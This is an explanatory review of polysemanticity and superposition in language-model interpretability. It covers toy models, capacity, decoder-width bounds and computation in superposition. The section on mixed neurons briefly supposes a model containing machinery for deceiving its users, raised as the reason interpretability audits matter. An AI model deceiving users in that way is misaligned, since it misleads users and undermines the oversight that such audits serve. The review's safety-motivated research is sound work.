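# Polysemanticity and superposition in language models, and whether structured weights separate features

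## What are features, and what makes a neuron polysemantic?

Polysemanticity is the tendency of single units in a neural network to respond to several unrelated things. It is a central problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network turns its input into its output by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers would like to explain a network by working out what each part does, and in a language model the neuron is the obvious part to start with, but many neurons have no single role that a person can name. Superposition, one hypothesis about the cause, has shaped much of the work on the problem since 2022.

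### The residual stream and the neuron

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Most current models are transformers, stacks of layers that keep one vector (a list of numbers) for every token position and update it step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If h is the stream at one position, a pair of layers does this:

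h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention layer (Attn) brings in information from other positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. Apart from a rescaling step that these equations omit, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

The neurons are inside the MLP layer, which in its standard form computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

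Each neuron has one row of the matrix W₁, one entry of b₁ and one column of W₂. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, using its row as the weights, and adds its entry of b₁. It then applies a nonlinear function σ to the sum, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies the neuron's column of W₂ by that activation and adds the product to the stream. So a neuron always adds to the stream in the same direction, and only the amount changes from token to token.

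An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A model with 70 million parameters has roughly 12,000 of these neurons in total, and one with 6.9 billion has roughly 524,000.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this token is inside a quotation". The field has no agreed definition beyond that. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for an interpretable property that most people would recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, requiring that a feature's activation both predict the concept and affect the model's behaviour. The paper also allows for concepts that a network uses but humans have no word for. A neuron that tracks such a concept could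 seem to a human observer to respond to unrelated inputs.

Most work also relies on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is approximately the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose "French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "quotation" the direction (0.8, −0.6). Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. A token with French at strength 2 and quotation at strength 1 then has the activation vector

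2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0)

The dot product of the vector with a feature's direction gives the feature's value. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For French this gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.0, and for quotation 2.0 × 0.8 − 1.0 × 0.6 = 1.0. Both readings are exact. Neither coordinate alone measures either feature, because each combines contributions from both. The first coordinate, 2.0, is 1.2 from French plus 0.8 from quotation.

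We can now add a third feature, "Python code", with the direction (1, 0). When only French is active on a token, at strength 2, the vector is (1.2, 1.6), so the reading for Python code is 1.2 even though that feature is inactive. This error, called interference, arises because the new direction overlaps with the others, and in two dimensions a third direction must overlap with at least one of them.

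Researchers still dispute how far real models fit this picture. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a single direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour predictably. But Barez and colleagues also collect counterexamples, including features that occupy several interacting dimensions, and treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

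### Why the neurons' axes are special

If features are directions, there is little reason to look at single coordinates in the residual stream. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, gives a model with the same behaviour and entirely different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, with a 200-million-parameter model and a rescaling step that favours no axis. A random rotation changed the model's loss (its average prediction error) by far less than a change of random seed does.

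The nonlinearity in an MLP layer removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the same vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the choice of axes. For this reason, researchers say that the neurons form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture treats specially, and that the residual stream has none.

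The axes of the residual stream should be arbitrary, but in a typical layer of the 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which would not happen with randomly chosen axes. After ruling out the other causes they could think of, the three researchers suspected Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate, but they did not consider the question settled.

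A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a privileged basis is the minimum needed for it to make sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable.

### A clean neuron and a mixed one

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature. Gurnee and colleagues found a good candidate in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, by training classifiers to recognise the language of a passage from the activations of very few neurons, sometimes just one. The neuron is active almost only on French text. Setting one such neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the loss on French rose by only 0.2%,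 so the larger model depends much less on any one neuron of this kind.

Even this neuron also fires on French names in text that is not French. Those names arguably belong to the same feature, but that depends on what counts as "French". Rare exceptions are a harder problem, because a neuron might respond to a second feature that appears once in many millions of tokens, and no ordinary sample of text would reveal it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore say that their context neurons appear monosemantic but that proving it is extremely difficult.

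A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. The standard example in a language model comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which have no obvious concept in common.

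A polysemantic neuron is easy to mistake for one that responds to a single feature when researchers look only at the passages that activate it most, which is the usual shortcut. Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for the 20 passages that most activated a neuron in the second layer of the smallest Pythia model. In 16 of them, the neuron fired on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Over a wider range of text, it also responds to many unrelated phrases, such as "prime factors".

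Polysemanticity can be observed by recording activations. Superposition is a hypothesis about its cause, namely that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If a layer responds to more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one, so superposition leads to polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. In the French and quotation example, both coordinates are mixed, although there are only two features for two dimensions and their directions do not overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the same point with a code that has one feature per neuron. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to both features, but no information is lost, and rotating it back restores one feature per neuron. They therefore define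 superposition without reference to neurons, requiring that feature directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover the features. Barez and colleagues write that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

### Finding out what a part does

A neuron can fire on French text even if the model doesn't use it to process French. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, and they rank the claim that a feature can be read from the activations near the bottom. Showing that the feature does something in the model requires an intervention.

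The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a part's activity and measuring how the output changes. Setting the activity to zero, as in the French experiment, is common but somewhat crude, because zero need not be a neutral value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Mean ablation instead replaces the activity with its average over some reference text. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) reports that mean-ablating a German counterpart of the French neuron, also in a Pythia model, raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

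Activation patching replaces the activity of one part of a model with that part's activity on a different input. For example, one might run a model on "The capital of France is", save the output of one layer, and insert it while the model processes "The capital of Italy is". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the layer's output is sufficient to move the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against concluding more, since patching other parts might have moved the answer just as well and the model might not require this layer. Inserting the layer's output from the Italy prompt into the France run tests whether the layer is necessary for the model to answer Paris.

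Researchers use these tools to look for circuits. A circuit is a small set of model parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads (the units of an attention layer) that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" has just appeared again, the heads raise the probability of "B". Researchers can check a circuit by ablating everything outside it and seeing whether the behaviour remains.

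### What mixed neurons cost a reader or an editor

When the neuron described by Bricken and colleagues is active, a reader can tell that the text contains a citation, dialogue, an HTTP request or Korean, but not which. If a later neuron also mixes four features, a strong weight between the two could stand for any of sixteen pairings, and perhaps only one of them matters to the behaviour under study. A circuit made of such neurons has this ambiguity at every node.

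Polysemantic neurons cause the most difficulty when researchers want to show that a model lacks something. To say with confidence that a model has no machinery for deceiving its users, for example, one would want a complete list of its features. If every neuron were monosemantic, a list of the neurons would be enough. When neurons are polysemantic, nobody knows when the list is complete, which is the main reason Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave for treating superposition as a safety problem.

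Weights can be misleading even when the units they connect are interpretable. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer in which researchers replaced the neurons with more interpretable components, then computed the direct weights between tokens, components and outputs. The largest such weight from the token "IN" to an output favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This is probably because all these connections share a narrow residual stream, so some large weights are by-products of compression. A method for making weights readable has to deal with these by-products as well as with polysemantic neurons.

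Mixed neurons also make editing harder, because removing one to suppress a feature disturbs the other features it represents. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from words with two meanings. Some neurons respond differently to "bank" the lender and "bank" the side of a river. Ablating those that favour the financial sense made a model worse at predicting financial sentences but not river sentences. Across ten such words, ablating neurons that separate the senses was 5 to 72 times more targeted than ablating neurons that don't. The comparison is imperfect because a neuron that responds to "bank" in either sense may still represent a single feature, the word itself, and because ablating the neurons that don't separate the senses of "bank" hardly affected either kind of sentence.

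### Two remedies

In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues described three approaches to superposition: find the features after training, build models without superposition, or combine the two. The first has received most of the effort. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a trained model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This leaves the original model and its performance unchanged. But researchers then interpret the dictionary, which is an approximation fitted to the model, and its entries may or may not be the units the model computes with.

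The alternative is to train a network whose own neurons and weights are easier to read. The explanation then describes the model itself, but the constraint may reduce performance. Elhage, Hume and colleagues expected a large reduction. A year later Bricken and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, were even more pessimistic. They had trained models in which only a few neurons, or even just one, could be active at once, and the neurons stayed polysemantic. Those experiments constrained activations, but other researchers constrain the weights, by giving neurons positions in space, penalising long connections or removing nearly all connections. Whether that makes neurons less polysemantic has to be tested separately.

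## How can a network store more features than it has dimensions?

Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so a network that stores a third feature in two dimensions will sometimes get its value wrong. Storing it can still be worthwhile if these errors are rare. Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with a network small enough to inspect completely, and most of the later theory builds on their model.

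### The toy model

The model compresses a list of n feature values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore the list. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers made up the data. Each feature value xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The compression step is

h = Wx

The matrix W has one column wᵢ for each feature. That column is the feature's direction, and h corresponds to the activation vector of a real network. The restoration step reuses the same matrix, transposed:

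x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

For each feature, this takes the dot product of h with wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the importance-weighted squared error, summed over the training inputs:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

The model needs its final ReLU to store more features than it has dimensions. Without it, the best solution is to keep the m most important features at right angles to each other and drop the rest, however sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained the version with the ReLU to represent 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the model stored only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap. The most important features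 were the last to share dimensions.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is simple enough to solve by hand, as Shi and colleagues do. Suppose there are two features and one dimension. Each feature is either off (0) or on (1), and each is on for 5% of inputs, independently of the other. Let W be the row (1, −1), so that the two features point in opposite directions. Then

h = x₁ − x₂

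With a bias of zero, the toy model's formula reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). There are only four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Share of inputs | h | Reading of x₁ | Reading of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and the model reads both as absent. The alternative is to give the whole dimension to the first feature and always read the second as absent, which is wrong on 5% of inputs. The expected squared error, summed over the two features, is 0.005 when they share the dimension and 0.05 when the first has it alone. Sharing has the lower error whenever each feature is on for less than half of the inputs.

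A linear decoder does much worse with the same h. It can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, and its best estimate of the first feature is h/2 + 0.05. This gives 0.55 instead of 1 when only the first feature is on, and −0.45 instead of 0 when only the second is on. Half of the variance of h comes from the other feature, so the best linear decoder explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU decoder explains 94.7% at this frequency, and its share approaches 100% as the features become rarer. A researcher who tests for a feature with a linear classifier could therefore get a poor score even though the network stores the feature and can recover it accurately.

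### Why the change is sudden

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store two features in one dimension, using their continuous feature values. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the share of inputs on which features are active from 100% down to 1%. Depending on these settings, the networks dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features in opposite directions. They also calculated the loss of each arrangement. Where the loss curves cross, the best arrangement switches abruptly, which they call a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

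Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath, in a published comment on the original work, used an exact calculation to find another regime beyond the three candidates. When both features are important and often active, the model can represent them with the same direction. It then stores something like their sum, so the two features can't be distinguished.

Sparsity favours sharing dimensions because, as features become rarer, the errors from sharing fall faster than the benefit. Storing one more feature reduces the loss on inputs where that feature is active, but its overlap with the others adds errors elsewhere. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes every negative error, and a small negative bias can remove small positive ones, though it also slightly shrinks the true readings. Many of the remaining errors occur only when two features are active at once. If every feature becomes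 half as frequent, a given feature is active half as often, but a given pair is active together only a quarter as often.

Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022), with a quadratic objective, in which whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis rather than on sparsity itself. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is large for a feature that usually stays near one value and occasionally jumps. In this model, features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. An on/off feature that is active 5% of the time has a kurtosis of about 18, whereas one that is active half the time has a kurtosis of 1.

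### Interference, capacity and the shapes that features form

The general formula for reading a feature in the toy model, before the bias and the ReLU, is

wᵢ · h = ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction. The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, and each other feature contributes to it in proportion to its own activity and to its overlap with feature i.

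To measure how much room a feature has, researchers use its capacity:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, meaning a whole dimension. In the example above, both directions have length 1 and their dot product is −1, so each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2. The capacities of all features cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

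When Elhage and colleagues stored five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Each direction then has two neighbours 72 degrees away, with a dot product of 0.31, and two more distant companions at 144 degrees, with a dot product of −0.81. The capacity is

1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.4

The five features in the pentagon have a capacity of 0.4 each, which uses up both dimensions exactly. If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the false readings for the two distant features, and the bias has to offset those for the two neighbours. When the researchers made one of the five features rarer, the other four moved closer to it. When it became rare enough, the other four formed two opposite pairs and the model stopped representing the rare feature.

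With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the capacities clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape. The fractions were 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which have eight corners in three dimensions. Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem in physics of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel each other.

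Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, proved why the toy model's features settle into such shapes. When the capacities add up to the full number of dimensions, the features must split into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features in different groups don't interfere with each other. Within each subspace, the directions must be evenly balanced. In their example, which has five features in three dimensions, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The first three features have a capacity of 2/3 each and the other two have 1/2 each, which adds up to 3.

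Features in a language model may not form pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly a quirk of their set-up, in which features were independent and equally important. When they made features always active together, the model placed them at right angles if it had room, side by side if it had less, and merged them into one if space was tighter still. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other, where the ReLU removes the interference. The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues uses the same capacity measure, but in some cases it packs features into one large block where the original model forms small shapes.

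Interference also makes the toy model more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input designed to cause a large error. This vulnerability more than tripled as features began to share dimensions. An attacker can slightly change many features that overlap with a target feature, and their interference adds up in the model's estimate of the target.

### How many dimensions does a decoder need?

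The toy model shows which arrangements training produces. Separate work examines how many dimensions would be enough if one could choose the directions freely. The answer depends strongly on k, the largest number of features active on the same input, and only weakly on n, the total number of features the layer can store. It also depends on the decoder, and linear decoders matter most for neural networks because a neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of its inputs.

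A rough calculation explains most of the results. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±1/√m. If k features are active, reading one feature picks up about k of these overlaps as error. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to about k/√m, so m must grow with k² to keep the error small. In a typical case they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √(k/m), so m only needs to grow with k. The required m also includes a factor of log n because the error has to stay small for all n features at once.

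Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that the worst case is nearly as bad as this calculation suggests. They required one linear map to read each of the n features to within a fixed error, for every possible combination of k active features. About k² log n dimensions are enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary. The required width therefore grows nearly quadratically with k. For a fixed k, though, the number of features the layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

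The lower bound was harder to prove because a decoder doesn't have to read a feature along the direction in which the network stores it. Even if the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a decoder can separate them perfectly by reading "cat" along a direction at right angles to "happy", and "happy" along one at right angles to "cat". To show that this freedom doesn't help enough, Garg and colleagues considered a table of the overlaps between every reading direction and every storage direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each feature has to register in its own reading. But a table built from only m dimensions can't have large entries on the diagonal and tiny ones elsewhere if m is too small, so every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature suffers noticeable interference from at least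 2k others. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and an input on which those k are active pushes the error past the allowed limit.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the decoder doesn't lower this bound, which applies to decoders that must work for every combination of features, however rare. In the example of two features in one dimension, the ReLU decoder did much better on average because the two features were rarely on together, but it still failed every time they were.

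*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) examines when the toy model's formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), correctly identifies which features are on, given that each is either on or off. In one example, 50 features are arranged in 25 dimensions so that any two directions have a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7. With three features on, interference can raise the reading of a feature that is off to at most 3/7 and lower that of a feature that is on to no less than 5/7, so a threshold between the two values separates them. With four features on, both limits are 4/7, so no threshold works for every combination. Correct identification is therefore guaranteed only for up to three features, although the paper also shows an input with six features on for which the same arrangement gives the correct result.

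Their theorems generalise this contrast. In the best arrangements, the formula works for every combination of up to about √m active features. If the active features are chosen at random, it almost always works for nearly m/log n of them.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, reached the same conclusion for a purely linear decoder with randomly chosen directions. For any given set of k active features, about k log n dimensions are enough with high probability. With a million features, 20 of them active, a permitted error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula without noise gives about 3,060 dimensions. The figure is about 103,000 for the random construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every combination. Both widths are sufficient, and a better design might need fewer dimensions, but only the smaller one is anywhere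 near the width of a residual stream.

A more elaborate decoder can cover every combination without the quadratic growth in dimensions. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that reconstructs signals from few measurements, has studied this problem since the 2000s. One of its methods, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed h. If the feature directions are suitable, as randomly chosen ones usually are, it recovers any k active features exactly from about k log(n/k) dimensions.

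| Decoder | Combinations covered | Dimensions needed, leaving out constants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of k features | At least (k²/log k) log(n/k); k² log n is enough | Garg and colleagues |
| One linear map | Any given combination, with high probability | k log n is enough | Vompa |
| Linear map with bias and ReLU | Every combination of k features | At least (k²/log k) log(n/k) | Garg and colleagues |
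| Linear map with bias and ReLU | Random combinations of about k features | Somewhat more than k log n is enough | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination of k features | k log(n/k) is enough | Shi and colleagues |

Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for each input, which a single layer can't do. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can run a similar iterative decoder, so a model might in principle use features that no linear decoder could extract. It is unknown whether trained models do this.

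No decoder can recover information that compression has destroyed. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by representing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point. If the inputs are sparse enough that at most two of the three primaries are present, the salmon pink is ruled out and each point represents only one colour.

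All these guarantees assume that the decoder's designer knows the directions. A researcher studying a trained model has to find the directions first, and the theorems about width don't provide a method for finding them.

### Computing with stored features

To test whether a network can also compute with features in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each input feature, which could be positive or negative. Two neurons per feature are enough to do this, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with six neurons and three features learned this solution. The researchers then trained another network with 100 features and only 40 neurons. It used each neuron for one feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, it used neurons for several features and approximated the absolute value of more features than it had neurons.

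Part of the method could be traced in one of these networks. A neuron takes in one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −1/2, and passes its activation to the corresponding outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the right size, since 2 × 1/2 and 1/2 × 2 both equal 1, but it also leaks into the other's output. The first feature reaches the second output at 2 × 2 = 4 times its size, while the second reaches the first output at only a quarter of its size. This concentrates the interference in the second output, and another neuron cancels it by strongly suppressing that output whenever the large leak would occur. The suppression pushes the output below zero, and the final ReLU then sets it to zero.

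Computing features nevertheless takes many more neurons than the number of dimensions needed to store them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that compute logical ANDs, such as "the text is French and inside a quotation". If only a few of N such results are true at once, storing them takes only about log N dimensions. To compute them, the network's weights have to specify which pairs of inputs to combine and where each result should go. N results can be ordered in N! ways, and specifying one order takes about N log N bits. A layer with m neurons reading from m others has m² weights, so if the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, m must be at least about √(N log N). For a million results, ignoring constants, that is about 4,500 neurons to compute what 20 dimensions could store. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes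 close to this limit when at most two inputs are active.

The bound applies to a network design that must be able to produce any requested list of ANDs. A fixed task can need a smaller network. Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes the AND of every possible pair of inputs. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires only if at least two of its inputs are on. The average output of the neurons connected to both A and B then indicates whether A and B are both on. Other active inputs sometimes make these neurons fire too, but if few inputs are on, this is rare and averaging keeps the resulting error small.

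In theory, the number of neurons this design needs grows only as the eighth power of log n, where n is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that power is about 25 billion (using base-2 logarithms), so the result is of little use for networks of realistic size. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as √n.

Hänni and colleagues also found that a suitable random layer, with no training, makes all these ANDs readable to some accuracy. So if a classifier can read "French and inside a quotation" from a model's activations, that is no evidence that the model learned to compute it.

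### The dispute over compressed computation

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have an example in which it did. In a set-up they called compressed computation, a network with 50 neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The trained network achieved a lower loss than it would have by computing 50 of them perfectly and ignoring the other 50.

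Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The original network first embedded its 100 inputs in 1,000 dimensions along random directions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Random directions overlap slightly, so each output received small amounts of the other inputs. This is mathematically the same as training a plain one-layer network on the target

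y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs. The network could lower its loss by fitting the mixing term without computing any additional ReLUs.

Several experiments support this account. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse inputs. Making M larger increased the advantage up to a point. When the researchers took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, its loss immediately returned to that of the simple strategy. This rules out the possibility that mixing only helps training find a good solution, which the network could then keep. But the researchers could not fully explain the trained weights. A solution they built by hand from M alone beat the simple strategy but not the trained network.

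Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then found a version that does work. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, so he was partly correcting his own earlier work. The new version removes both the residual connection and the mixing, and penalises the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one feature and none on another, or an error of 0.7 on both. The total loss is nearly the same under squared error, at 1 and 0.98, but the fourth power gives 1 and 0.48. Training with the fourth power therefore strongly favours handling all features moderately well.

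With squared error, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the rest. With fourth-power error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was roughly 1/28 of the simple strategy's. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of solution.

The researchers found that each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons. Each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features, so only the combination of active neurons identifies a feature. To test this, the researchers took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons belonging to another feature. In every case, the network's strongest output was the second feature. Because the sets overlap, an active feature also affects the outputs for other features. The network reduces the resulting error by making all its outputs somewhat too small.

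This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, although the network has a single layer and does a very simple task. The experiment also shows that the solution depends heavily on the loss. Language models train on a third loss, based on the probability they give to the correct next token, and the experiment doesn't show which solution that loss would favour.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also replaced the learned sets of neurons with sets they generated so that no two overlapped too much. The best of these networks had only three adjustable numbers in its weights, and its loss was 12% higher than the trained network's. As long as the sets are well spread out, it makes little difference which features share a neuron, so the mixture of features each neuron responds to in this network is largely arbitrary.

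## Why do neurons become polysemantic?

A neuron may respond to several unrelated features because the layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own, but this can also happen in a layer with room for all of them. The features' directions may not line up with the neurons, two features may have ended up on the same neuron by chance, or a researcher may be counting one complicated feature as several simple ones. Recordings of a single neuron can look much the same in all of these cases, but the remedies differ, since adding neurons helps with a shortage but not with misalignment.

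### Too few neurons

When a network has too few neurons, some but not all features have to share them. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) worked out which features share by treating capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies, as a limited resource.

The best way to allocate this limited capacity is to give each small increment to the feature where it reduces the loss most. At the optimum, an extra increment would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets its own dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount when the feature already has a full dimension. The network leaves a feature out if even the first increment would reduce the loss by less.

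Scherlis and colleagues calculated the capacities for a small network that has to output Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the network adds up the squares and a bias. The features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If their kurtosis k is above 3, the best capacity for feature i is

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

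Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. The number λ is the minimum marginal benefit that justifies giving a feature more capacity, and it is set so that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

Suppose that there are two neurons and four features, with importances of 8, 3.2, 2.8 and 1. The best capacities then depend on the kurtosis, which is higher for rarer features:

| Kurtosis | Importance 8 | Importance 3.2 | Importance 2.8 | Importance 1 |
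|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

With a kurtosis of 5, λ is 4. Giving slightly more capacity to either of the two features that share a dimension would reduce the loss at a rate of 32 per unit of capacity. The rate is 128 for the most important feature, but that feature already has the maximum capacity. The rate is only 8 for the least important feature, so the network gives it no capacity.

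The kurtosis matters because this network can make two kinds of error. It can give a feature's square the wrong weight, or it can respond to products such as x₁x₂, which the target doesn't contain. Sharing a dimension between features causes the second kind. The loss counts errors in the weights k − 1 times and errors from products twice, so a higher kurtosis makes the penalty for sharing smaller relative to the penalty for wrong weights.

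Elhage and colleagues saw a similar progression in a network with five ReLU neurons. When each feature was active on at least half the inputs, every neuron was monosemantic. When each was active on 20% to 50% of inputs, the three most important features kept their own neurons, and the next three features shared the other two neurons in a kind of binary code. When each was active on 12% of inputs, only one neuron was still monosemantic.

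So a shortage of neurons should affect the less important features first, and the most important ones should keep neurons that respond only to them. The features' directions must also overlap. A list of what each neuron responds to can't establish that overlap. As Shi and colleagues point out, the stronger evidence would be a count of recoverable features that exceeds the number of neurons.

How many features a neuron mixes depends on how the overlapping directions are grouped. The directions form small groups in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, so one can choose axes along which each neuron mixes only a few features. In the squaring network, they form a single large group, and neurons mix many features whichever axes one chooses.

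Capacity also doesn't depend on whether features align with neurons. The squaring network adds up its squared neuron values, which gives the squared length of a vector, and rotating a vector doesn't change its length. A feature with a full dimension to itself could therefore still be spread across all the neurons. Enough dimensions make monosemantic neurons possible, but something else has to align the features with individual neurons.

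### Features turned away from the neuron axes

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents only two features, "French" with strength a and "quotation" with strength b. In the simplest arrangement, one neuron equals a and the other equals b. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees gives

neuron 1 = 0.71a − 0.71b

neuron 2 = 0.71a + 0.71b

where 0.71 is approximately 1/√2. The neurons then have these values:

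| Input | a | b | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Quotation only | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

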